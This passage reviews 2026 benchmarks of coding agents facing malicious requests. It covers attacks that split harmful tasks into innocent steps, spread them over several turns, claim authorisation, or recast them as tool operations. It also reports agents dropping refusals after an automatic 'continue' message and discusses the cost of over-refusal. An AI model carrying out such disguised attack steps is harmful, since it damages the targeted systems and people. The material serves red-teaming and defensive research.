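Of the 182 written requests, 80 contain openly malicious words. The other 102 describe what the program should do without such words. With GPT-4.1, OpenHands had an attack success rate of 15% on the openly malicious requests and 49% on the indirect ones. The rate rose from 26% to 72% with Qwen3-235B and from 64% to 92% with DeepSeek-R1. The average for all seven models rose from 45% to 71%.

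Saha and colleagues report two different attack success rates for o1 on indirect requests. In their summary the rate is 65%, which is why they claim o1 had the largest relative increase of any model. In their full breakdown it is 26%, with a compliance rate of 29%. Under their definitions, attack success can't exceed compliance, and their published average is correct only if o1's rate is 26%. So o1's rate probably rose from 19% to 26%, a much smaller increase than they claim.

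The results suggest that the models were reacting to alarming words. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern in models without agents. But the 80 open requests and the 102 indirect ones may also differ in what they ask for, because RMCBench sorted one pool of requests by whether they contained malicious keywords and did not use pairs that differed only in wording.

Some indirect requests may also give the agent too little reason to refuse. Software that sends heavy traffic to a server can be used to attack it or to test its capacity, and a competent programmer might write it without asking questions. The judge is told to assume that the requested function is malicious, so it would count that program as a successful attack. The 49% therefore probably includes both cases where the agent ignored the evidence and cases where it had very little.

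The size of the effect also depends on the harness. The rise from 15% to 49% came from GPT-4.1 in OpenHands. When Saha and colleagues ran the same model and requests in SWE-agent, another open-source harness, attack success rose only from 29% to 33%. In OpenAI's Codex, it rose from 16% to 37%, but that test used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini because GPT-4.1 was no longer available there. Attack success was higher for the indirect requests in all three harnesses.

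### The same model alone and in an agent

To isolate the agent's effect, Saha and colleagues also sent the openly worded requests directly to the seven models. They did not make this comparison for the indirect requests or the tests with existing code. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Model | Alone | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% |
| o1 | 10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% |
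| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 32% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |

Saha and colleagues report a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven ratios. The average rate rose about 1.4-fold, from 31% to 45%. Three of the seven rates for models alone don't correspond to any whole number of requests out of 80, so the number of scored requests probably varied.

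GPT-4.1 is the exception, but its agent may have been no less willing to help than the model alone. According to the logs, it agreed to help in about 35% of cases, almost the same rate. But it often stopped to ask a clarifying question, which a real attacker would have answered but nobody could in an unattended run. The folder stayed empty, so the run didn't count as a successful attack.

For the other six models, Saha and colleagues attribute the result to refusals that were later reversed. A refusal would normally end the agent's turn, but in their unattended set-up, the harness automatically sent a message telling the agent to continue without waiting for a human. The model then used a planning tool and wrote a plan that described the task as something milder. It created a file on the next pass and expanded partial code into a complete program over further passes.

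The automatic message in that sequence was written for all kinds of tasks, to keep an agent from stalling when no one is watching. After a refusal, it acts as an instruction to try again, so the model gave up its refusal without anyone arguing against it.

This makes it hard to say how much of the increase comes from tools and planning and how much from the automatic message. Sending the same message to the model alone after each refusal would help separate the two effects. The evidence for the reversals is also fairly weak. Saha and colleagues inspected the logs, but they illustrate the pattern with a single run from GPT-4.1, the model whose rate fell, and don't report how many refusals the agents reversed.

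Even so, the problem matters in practice because people run coding agents unattended. A harness could treat a refusal as final instead of prompting the model to continue. Saha and colleagues recommend preserving refusals across later steps and recording the reason for any reversal. They also found that a short safety instruction in the system prompt made most models they tried less compliant.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

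GPT-4.1 failed to comply with 67% of the written requests in JAWS-Bench, but with only 2% of the single-file tasks. Young and Moody report that it refused just 0.5% of risky requests in CIRCLE, which tests whether a hosted code interpreter will run programs that use up its processor, memory or disk space. These figures could all be correct, but none of them is GPT-4.1's general refusal rate.

In a May 2026 review of thirteen prompt collections, Young and Moody attribute such differences partly to the prompts. Some researchers wrote their prompts by hand, others took them from real malware, and others had a model generate thousands of variations. The collections also divide malware into different categories.

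Some collections also mix requests for software with requests for explanations. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that refusing to write a keylogger differs in an important way from refusing to explain how one works, and that a combined refusal rate hides the difference. Young and Moody cite a then-unpublished study of their own in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but far fewer requests for the corresponding code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 72 percentage points across models.

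Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 45% of requests for code. On a set split evenly between the two, its refusal rate would be 70%. The same model's rate would be 50% if explanations made up only a tenth of the set.

RedCode and JAWS-Bench also define outcomes differently. RedCode's main test records whether the agent rejects the task, tries and fails, or succeeds, whereas the judge in JAWS-Bench could count an unfinished attempt as a refusal. RedCode's scripts check the system directly, for example by looking for a file that the agent was told to delete, which is more reliable than asking a model to infer the outcome from a transcript. Many of RedCode's tasks also involve code that is merely insecure, such as a program that handles random numbers badly. Running such code can be risky, but few programmers would expect an agent to refuse it as malicious.

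All the tasks in JAWS-Bench are malicious, so it can't measure false refusals. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

The judges are another source of error, and an agreement statistic helps to show how large it is. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two judges choose the same label, but judges who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Statistics of the kappa family correct for this:

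$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections reported such a statistic for its refusal labels. It is possible to calculate one for RMCBench, because Chen and colleagues published a comparison between GPT-4's labels and their own on 269 responses. The labels matched in 237 cases, so $p_o$ is 0.88. Chance agreement would be about 0.52, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. (They report a weighted accuracy of 96%, which sounds better.)

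That is decent agreement, but in 27 of the 32 disagreements, GPT-4 called a response harmful when the human reviewers called it unclear, often because it contained only a meaningless fragment of code. The refusal rate is more reliable, since GPT-4 correctly labelled all 60 responses that the reviewers counted as refusals and mislabelled only five others as refusals.

At least three collections offer a human baseline for their judge, although Young and Moody say that none does. RMCBench has the comparison described above, and Young and Moody's own review describes one for MalwareBench, in which GPT-4o agreed with experts on about 80% of 300 responses. The revised version of JAWS-Bench reports a human check of 100 outputs, which disagreed with the judge about harm in three cases, all from the empty workspace. A check of 50 decisions about whether code ran found no mistakes, which still allows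 for an error rate of up to about 6%.

Young and Moody's companion paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), reports agreement among five judging models that sorted 1,554 prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Their agreement makes the prompt set easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how reliably a judge can recognise a refusal.

Better agreement between a person and a model wouldn't settle what should count as a refusal. If both follow the JAWS-Bench instructions, they will count a malicious file with an unfilled gap as a refusal, even when the agent spent all 100 steps trying to fill it.

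## Tests that split a harmful task into steps

In JAWS-Bench, the agent can always see the malicious aim, either in the request or in the code that comes with it. Other researchers split a harmful task into smaller requests, none of which is meant to reveal the aim on its own. They give an agent the whole task, then the split version, and compare how often it refuses and how often it does the harm.

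Some tests clear the agent's memory between requests, so the agent may have no evidence of the harm. Others keep the whole conversation, so the agent usually has that evidence by the last request.

### How DecompBench works

The most careful test without memory is DecompBench, which Kothamasu and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised by October. Earlier tests split harmful tasks written for other purposes. Some of those tasks don't split cleanly, because a step still reveals the harmful aim or the sequence doesn't resemble what a real attacker would do.

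Kothamasu and colleagues therefore wrote tasks to be split into steps, using four criteria. Each task had to be harmful as stated and need several steps that depend on one another. Each step had to be harmless when seen alone. The whole task also had to be too hard for a weak model with no safety training, because otherwise an attacker could use that model and would have no reason to split the task.

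The researchers outlined 101 attacks by hand and filled in the outlines from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o turned the results into written tasks that state the outcome the attacker wants but not how to achieve it. The researchers then checked every task themselves. The final set has 253 tasks in eight categories: data theft, destruction of data or systems, tampering with audit records, harassment of individuals, unauthorised access, financial crime, social engineering, and attacks on code and its supply chain. The tasks run on working copies of real services, including a PostgreSQL database, the code-hosting system GitLab and the file store OwnCloud. On average, each task involves between two and three services.

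GPT-4o also divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks, or about six per task. In the divided setting, the agent receives one subtask at a time and loses the conversation after each, but the state $W$ of the files and services carries over. This represents an attacker who sends each step from a different account.

Each task has a list of checkpoints, such as a new row in a database or a file uploaded to a server. Automatic checks of the environment decide about three-quarters of them. GPT-4o helps judge the rest, for example whether a forged document is plausible, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 91% of a sample of 150. An attack counts as a full success only if it passes every checkpoint. A refusal counts only if the agent explicitly declines the whole task or at least one subtask, so an agent that tries and fails doesn't get credit for caution, though it could in JAWS-Bench.

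### Refusals and completed attacks

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven models in OpenHands with their default safety settings.

| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: full success | Divided task: refused | Divided task: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
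| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and between 42.7% and 68.3% of the divided ones. The exception, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open model that refused few of the whole tasks. Every agent refused less often in all eight categories when the tasks were divided.

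The figures for GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen are averages of three runs. The other four models had one run each, which leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points on a success rate near 50%. Chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but the fall in refusals is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer of the split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. More frequent refusals explain only part of the difference. Sol refused about 11 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5-mini but completed 20 points fewer. Opus 5 refused about 8 points more than Haiku 4.5 and completed 25 points fewer. After reading some of the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the difference to "overthinking". Another possibility is that the larger models sometimes left out a suspicious part without saying so, which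 the scoring would count as a lack of skill. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

### How often the agents refused a single step

Since a refusal of any one subtask counts as a refusal of the task, the agents must have refused single subtasks even less often than the table suggests. Suppose an agent refuses each of $n$ subtasks with probability $q$, independently of the others. The share of tasks with at least one refusal is then

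$$R = 1 - (1-q)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - (1-R)^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 6$, GLM-5.3's rate of 5.5% per task implies that it refused about 0.9% of subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% implies about 3.0%. The other four agents with high refusal rates on whole tasks fall between these two.

Refusals probably weren't independent, because some tasks are harder to disguise than others. Counting one refusal per affected task gives a lower limit without assuming independence. Sol refused at least one subtask in 42 tasks, so it refused at least 42 of the 1,522 subtasks, or 2.8%. If it averaged two refusals in each of those tasks, the share would be 5.5%. The estimates of 1% to 3% are therefore close to the lowest possible values.

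Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three safety classifiers on the same subtasks. On average, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of them, Granite Guardian 4.1 flagged 3.0% and Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%. An agent with an independent 3% chance of refusing each subtask would refuse 16.7% of six-step tasks, which is almost exactly Sol's rate. So the agents refused single steps about as often as the classifiers flagged them, or somewhat less often, as one would expect if most steps contained no sign of the attack.

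One weakness of the comparison is that the classifiers saw only the wording of each subtask, while an agent could also open files left by earlier steps. Kothamasu and colleagues also don't report whether the agents refused the same subtasks that the classifiers flagged.

Judging each step more strictly would also block many honest requests. An agent that judges steps independently would have to refuse about 32% of them to refuse at least one step in 90% of six-step tasks. Most of those steps look like ordinary work, so honest users would be refused at a similar rate, as the earlier limit on single-step rules implies. DecompBench contains no legitimate tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the agents already refuse honest requests.

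### What dividing a task adds besides fewer refusals

Testing the fourth criterion, that the whole task must be hard, requires a control. Kothamasu and colleagues gave each whole task to a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its refusals. It refused none of the 253 tasks but didn't complete any of them. It passed 5.9% of the checkpoints, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 94% of the tasks.

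This result rules out the simplest objection, that an attacker could have used any unrestricted model, but stronger objections remain. The Llama model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, also an open model, completed about one whole task in six. The Llama model also never received the divided tasks, so an attacker who already has a good plan might need less help from a frontier agent than the control suggests.

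Having a plan made a large difference. The five closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not refuse in about 205 of their runs on whole tasks, but they fully succeeded in none of those runs, so refusals weren't the only obstacle. With a whole task, the agent must also work out how to reach the goal across several services, whereas a divided task already includes that plan. Qwen showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate rose from about 21% to 33% when the tasks were divided into steps.

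The 205 cases may be unusual, because agents might accept only the tasks they misunderstand. GLM-5.3 completed seven of the 26 whole tasks it accepted. Even so, some of the rise from 0% to 68% comes from tasks becoming easier to carry out, so the full rise does not measure how much harm refusals had been preventing. This should not reassure defenders much, because GPT-4o, a safety-trained model from 2024, wrote the plans.

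When attacks split into steps failed, the agent had usually attempted the task and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of incomplete tasks, depending on the agent. For four of the seven agents, the most common mistake was misusing a service, for example with a badly formed command. Other failures came from misreading a value saved in an earlier step or producing an unconvincing forgery. In more than half of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first mistake came in the last third of the steps.

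A real attacker could often repair such mistakes. DecompBench fixes the sequence in advance, and nobody checks the output between steps, corrects a bad value or rewords a step that the agent has refused. A patient attacker could therefore achieve higher full success rates. However, GPT-4o received details of the environment before it divided the tasks. The agents also already had access to services that an outsider would first have to get into, so the attacker in most of these tasks is more like a dishonest employee.

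The tasks also limit what DecompBench can show about coding agents. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half the set, and only five of the 101 outlines concern attacks on code and its supply chain. The agents run commands and edit files in the same kind of harness that programmers use, but much of the work is office administration and data handling.

DecompBench also does not show whether a developer who monitors accounts would connect the six requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) addresses a related question by running monitors on recorded traces of tasks split into steps. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the DecompBench results.

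### When the agent keeps the conversation

In February 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, but let the agent see earlier messages in the conversation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each of 365 harmful tasks, mostly from existing tests, into several user messages, or turns, with an average of just over three. The tasks use a file system, a command-line terminal, a database, a web browser and the note-taking service Notion. Six models attempted them in OpenHands, and GPT-4.1 judged from the logs whether each agent had completed the task, refused it or failed.

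| Agent | One turn: refused | One turn: completed | Several turns: refused | Several turns: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | 44.7% | 15.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.3% | 25.5% | 50.4% | 39.7% |
| Seed-1.6 | 21.9% | 63.3% | 9.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 65.5% | 6.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 34.0% | 55.1% | 7.7% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1% | 76.2% | 1.1% | 84.9% |

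On average, refusals fell from 33% to 15% and completed attacks rose from 55% to 71%. Li and colleagues' main text reports a 51% rate for GPT-5.2 over several turns, but that figure covers only file-system tasks.

The increase was largest for tasks that used the terminal, the tool closest to a coding agent's normal work. The share of attacks completed rose from 42% to 71% on these tasks and from 57% to 65% on tasks in the web browser. Of the 302 multi-turn runs that ended without a refusal or a completed attack, 74% failed for technical reasons, much as in DecompBench.

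Only about 30% of the sequences divide the task in the sense used here. The rest keep the harmful task intact and reach it indirectly. Success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar, at 69% for divided tasks and 73% for the others.

People may be better than models at writing these sequences. When four security testers spread 100 tasks over several turns by hand, Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 39% to 93%. In a different sample of 100 tasks, sequences written by a model raised it from 44% to 88%. The samples aren't matched, so the difference may not be real. But the results suggest that Li and colleagues' main figures don't exaggerate what a skilled attacker could achieve.

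Li and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on 170 legitimate tasks, and it refused none. It could therefore probably be somewhat stricter without refusing legitimate work, although these were general tasks, not chosen to resemble attacks.

By the final turn, an agent in this test can usually see everything it needs to recognise the harm, so carrying on counts as over-compliance, whereas most compliance in DecompBench does not.

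The smaller fall in refusals doesn't show that memory helps, because the two tests differ in too many other ways. Kothamasu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on both sets. It refused 90% of the whole tasks in DecompBench but only 55% of Li and colleagues' single-turn tasks, which suggests that Li and colleagues' set is less blatantly harmful. Once the tasks were divided, Haiku refused 6% in DecompBench and 20% in the other set. Kothamasu and colleagues think their steps look more innocent, which would produce the lower rate in DecompBench whether or not the agent had any memory.

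Two later papers partly support Li and colleagues. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports that tool-using agents completed substantially more illicit tasks over several turns than from single prompts. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests six open models on Li and colleagues' tasks, but it counts an attack as successful whenever the agent's final response isn't a refusal. That would include failed attempts, so the results can't confirm how often agents complete the attacks.

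### The same tasks with and without memory

A fair test of memory must give the same agent the same steps twice, with and without the earlier conversation. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) did this for programming work. Its agents received three tickets, the short work orders programmers use to divide up a project. Each ticket was for a routine change to a web application, but together the changes could create a security flaw. The attacker is someone who can write tickets, such as a malicious insider, and the victim is the company that runs the agent.

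Steinberg and Gal tested nine models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 199 such sets of tickets. They counted a set as a success if a fixed program could exploit the finished application. When each ticket started a new session, the success rate ranged from 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (GPT-5.3). The nine agents refused only twice in total.

Four of the agents also received direct requests to add the same flaws. The two Claude models mostly refused, and the two GPT models mostly wrote a safe version instead. At most about 20% of these requests produced vulnerable code.

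The same four agents then worked through the tickets again in a single session, so they could see all the earlier tickets and their own changes.

| Agent | New session for each ticket | One session for all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 85.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 42.9% |

Memory lowered the success rate by 2 to 23 percentage points. It made almost no difference to the Gemini and Kimi agents. Steinberg and Gal say that memory closes about half of the gap between the tickets and the outright request, but their figures don't support this. Even for GPT-5.3, the 23-point drop closes only about a third of the gap, and the drop for GPT-5.4 closes about 4%.

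Even when they could see all three tickets, the four agents built the flaw into 43% to 63% of the applications. This is the best available evidence that missing information isn't the whole explanation. But their failure differs from that of an agent that finishes obvious malware, because the tickets state no harmful purpose and Steinberg and Gal kept only sets that passed as ordinary engineering work. Five people reviewed the 21 stealthiest sets and found at least 80% of them unsuspicious. Many competent programmers would probably have missed these flaws too. Because the sets were selected for looking ordinary, the rates don't apply to tickets in general.

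### When the history states the aim

Memory can help much more if the conversation includes a plain statement of what the user wants. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models without tools on 75 real questions from a public security forum, split evenly among benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The models fully answered 74% of the questions when asked directly, but only 57% when the request came at the end of a dialogue that had approached it in stages.

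The agent tests found the opposite. The likely reason for the difference is that the dialogue kept the original question visible throughout, so splitting the task hid nothing and gave the model more chances to notice the risk. In the 105 cases where a model changed from a full answer to a refusal, 54% of the refusals referred to earlier parts of the dialogue, compared with 5% of the answers that stayed complete. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, instead became more willing to answer.

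Honest users paid for some of the extra caution. Full answers to the benign questions fell from 199 out of 200 to 180.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied whether the conversation history showed the assistant refusing or accepting the request. On 50 ambiguous requests, models gave full answers 75% of the time when asked directly, 58% after a refusal and 81% after an acceptance. The researchers had invented those earlier responses, so the models were reacting to an apparent precedent. The six-point rise is modest, and it comes from chat without tools. But splitting a task into steps naturally produces a history of agreement, which could offset some of the benefit of remembering the earlier steps.

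## Tests that present a harmful task as routine or authorised work

An attacker can put a whole harmful task into one request and make it look ordinary by describing it as maintenance, or as a security test that the owner has approved. Such requests are hard to judge because intruders and administrators run many of the same commands, such as those that list the accounts on a server, copy its database or delete old logs. Only the administrator has permission, but that permission is usually in a contract or an email that the agent never sees.

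### Permission the agent can't check

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that defence turns into attack gradually. Checking a private codebase for common weaknesses gives an attacker only a little help. Writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a weakness, completes the main technical work of an attack. A company's own security tester might need both. An agent that also finds vulnerable systems on the internet and runs the exploit against them has carried out most of the attack.

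They also wrote two requests to search a company's cloud storage, collect files that seemed to hold passwords, and then delete the access records. The requests differed only in their opening statement, but three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

A claim of permission costs an attacker nothing. If $m$ is the share of sessions that are malicious, and $m'$ is that share among sessions where the user claims permission, then

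$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{legitimate user})}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one session in 1,000 is malicious, and that 90% of attackers and 60% of legitimate testers say they have permission. Attackers are then 1.5 times as likely to make the claim, so it raises the chance of malice from 0.1% to 0.15%. The claim is very weak evidence of malice in this example because honest testers don't always think to mention their contract.

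Agents sometimes reject such claims. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a user who told Claude Code that he was a Wikipedia security engineer and asked it to test the site's login system. Claude Code refused because it could not verify the authorisation. They think this refusal was right, but an agent that refused every test of a real company's systems would soon be useless to professional security testers.

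*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) searched automatically for weaknesses in production agents and found some based on claimed authorisation in fifteen of eighteen settings. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

### Requests that leave out the purpose

A user can also avoid the question of permission by describing only technical operations. In JAWS-Bench, attacks succeeded more often when requests contained no openly malicious words, but those requests may also have asked for different things than the openly malicious ones.

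*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* addresses that problem with 1,040 matched pairs of prompts in 13 categories of harm. In each pair, one version recasts the harmful request as a series of tool operations. With the models set up as agents, refusal rates fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is better evidence that the description itself affects refusals. But a model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task, so the figures don't show how much more harm the agents would have done.

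*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built specifically for coding agents. Xu and colleagues divided cybersecurity into fields and subfields and generated requests in each that leave the harmful purpose unstated. Several language models then checked that fulfilling each request would give the user a real harmful capability. The final set has about 2,200 requests, which they used to test nine agents in OpenHands.

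The agents behaved much more safely in some fields of cybersecurity than in others, so a test that covers only malware could mislead. A guardrail that checked every step detected significantly more harmful cases than the agent did when it judged the prompt, but still missed a "non-trivial fraction". Xu and colleagues also had the agent's model predict its steps and their likely consequences before it acted. This "dry run" achieved a meaningful part of the guardrail's improvement without executing anything. Their abstract gives no rate for any agent, so the size of these effects is unclear from the abstract alone.

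The dry run is the most informative result because it gives the model no new facts. If imagining the consequences is enough to reveal the harm, the request already contained the evidence and the agent had failed to use it. The guardrail may have caught more cases because some facts emerged only during the work, though a separate checker might also just be stricter. A stricter checker could block legitimate work, since some of these requests, with the purpose removed, probably resemble what an administrator would ask for. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with legitimate requests.

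Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) in GitHub Copilot between April and June 2026. They found that 8 of 816 responses were unsafe in each of three baseline conditions, but all 816 were unsafe within a longer development task. They used one scripted protocol in one product, and the agent produced its responses in batches, so these were not 816 independent attempts. The unsafe material was text that the agent wrote into files. Two experts judged it specific and usable, but nobody carried out an attack with it.

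Approval can also seem to come from another agent. In some systems, one agent plans the work and another carries it out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* that researchers shouldn't compare such a system with a direct prompt and report the difference as a single "pipeline effect". That figure combines the effect of recasting a harmful aim as operational work, the planner's refusals, and the executor's tendency to act on delegated tasks. In an invented example, a model carries out 45% of harmful requests when a user asks directly. In a pipeline, the planner refuses half of the requests and the executor carries out 95% of the rest, for a total of 47.5%. The pipeline seems to make little difference, even though the executor carries out nearly every harmful instruction it receives.

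### Evidence the agent could look for

An agent with tools can investigate before it acts. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its graphical interface. A fact about a person made each task harmful, and the researchers varied where that fact appeared.

When the agent had to go through the page containing the fact to finish the task, that page loaded before the decision in every DeepSeek run, but 39% to 87% of those runs still ended in the harmful action, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email that the task didn't require, agents opened the email in at most 6% of runs in the main comparison, and more than 92% of runs ended in harm. A DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on opened the email in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of the runs where it opened the email and 88% of the runs where it didn't.

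The last comparison suggests that opening the email helps a great deal, but it wasn't controlled. The model chose when to open the email, and may have done so in runs where it was already suspicious. Coding agents might also behave differently, since they mostly work with files and commands.

### Judging the target

Jones and colleagues want agents to investigate as part of deciding whether to refuse. They argue that current refusals depend too much on the user's wording, especially the address of the target. Agents tend to refuse to attack a well-known website but agree to attack an address on the user's own machine, since that is normally a private test server. But the address doesn't prove what the target is. A tester can run a harmless copy of a website under its real name, and the agent would wrongly refuse to attack it. A local address can also lead to somebody else's live system, which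 the agent might then help attack.

Under their proposal, the agent would examine the target, work out what kind of system it is, and only then decide, using both what it found and what the user said. The decision would follow three categories:

| Category | Targets | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems | Always refuse |
| Yellow | Everything else | Depends on context |
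| Green | Practice systems and obvious dummies | Always allow |

The red category covers systems where an attack could cause immediate physical harm or large-scale disruption. Jones and colleagues present the list as a starting point and accept that most security work currently falls into the yellow category.

Examining a target can show that it is a hospital's real website, but not whether the hospital hired the user. The red category avoids this problem by making permission irrelevant. The drawback is that hospitals and power companies need security testers too. The problem remains unsolved in the yellow category.

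### Eight models and some real websites

Jones and colleagues built a test around the red category, with 29 challenges involving weaknesses in web applications. They ran eight models in OpenAI's Codex harness, with full autonomy and five attempts at each challenge.

Twenty of the challenges had two main versions, both at a real organisation's web address. In one, the agent found a bare dummy page with a weakness. In the other, it found the organisation's real website, to which the researchers had added a realistic vulnerable page. The other nine challenges used unmodified live websites, where agents were only allowed to study a feature and write a plan for testing it.

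The researchers also cut each transcript short after the agent first loaded the site and asked the model whether the target was a live system or a test environment. The table shows how often each model refused and how often it recognised a live system.

| Model | Dummy page: refused | Realistic site: refused | Realistic site: recognised | Live site: refused | Live site: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
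| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 13% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% | 0% | 75% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% | 4% | 44% |

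Most of the models refused more often when the target was a harmless dummy than when it looked real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time with the dummy and never when the target looked like the real website of a power company or a hospital.

The realism of the site can hardly explain this. The request also changed between versions. For the dummy pages, the researchers asked the agent to find and exploit weaknesses, but for the realistic and live sites, they described a professional assessment with set limits. Jones and colleagues think this description persuaded the models, and that is the most likely explanation. But they didn't try both descriptions on the same site, so the test can't separate the effects of the description and the site. For the live sites, the agent also only had to write a plan, which is less harmful than carrying one out.

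When the researchers asked models why they had complied with the request, most cited the stated limits of the assessment. In the live-site tests, 69% of the explanations mentioned defensive purposes, although the request had not mentioned any. The models gave these explanations after the fact, so they may not describe what caused the decision. Claude Opus 4.5 apologised in its explanations and asked for proof of authorisation, but a user could easily forge such proof.

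In the paper's tests on realistic sites, only 18 of 800 runs showed the desired behaviour, which is to inspect the target and then refuse. That figure understates how often the agents refused, because it excludes refusals made without first looking at the site. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but only 13 of those refusals counted. Across all eight models, refusals stopped the task in at least 83 runs, or about 10%, which is still poor for targets that an agent is supposed to refuse every time.

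The study also reports that nearly all the capable models inspected the live sites before deciding. This is weak evidence of caution, because their instructions were to explore the site first.

The recognition figures are more troubling, because Sonnet identified 80% of the live sites as real when asked but refused none of them. The question itself may have prompted the recognition, so the figures don't prove that the agent recognised the danger while it worked. They do show that the first page usually contained enough information to recognise a live system. When the researchers served the realistic sites under a local address, the models recognised them as live at most 15% of the time, and four of the eight never did.

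The eight models are no longer current. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both appear in DecompBench, but neither has a published result on this test. The percentages may be out of date, but a better model still couldn't tell from a website whether its owner had agreed to a test.

### Judging the content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose deciding whether to refuse a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose. They developed their framework by having experts label requests and then looking for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different decisions.

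The framework has five properties. The two harm properties are how much of an attack the model would perform and how damaging that attack could be. The two benefit properties are how much the answer could improve someone's security and how often legitimate users ask for such things. The fifth property, technical complexity, affects both harm and benefit, because an answer that requires expertise adds more to what a novice attacker or defender could do alone.

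A response could support several different attacks. For each possible attack $a$, let $\Delta p_a$ be the amount by which the response raises the attacker's chance of success and $H_a$ the harm if the attack succeeds. One way to write the worst case is

$$U = \max_a \; \Delta p_a H_a.$$

Suppose a response raises the chance of a small theft, with a harm of 10 units, from 50% to 60%, and the chance of a major breach, with a harm of 1,000 units, from 1.0% to 1.5%. Multiplying each increase in probability by its harm gives 1 and 5, so the worst case is 5 and the average is 3. Linder and colleagues allow either method. A developer who uses the worst case rather than the average will refuse more requests whose danger comes from one unlikely but very damaging use.

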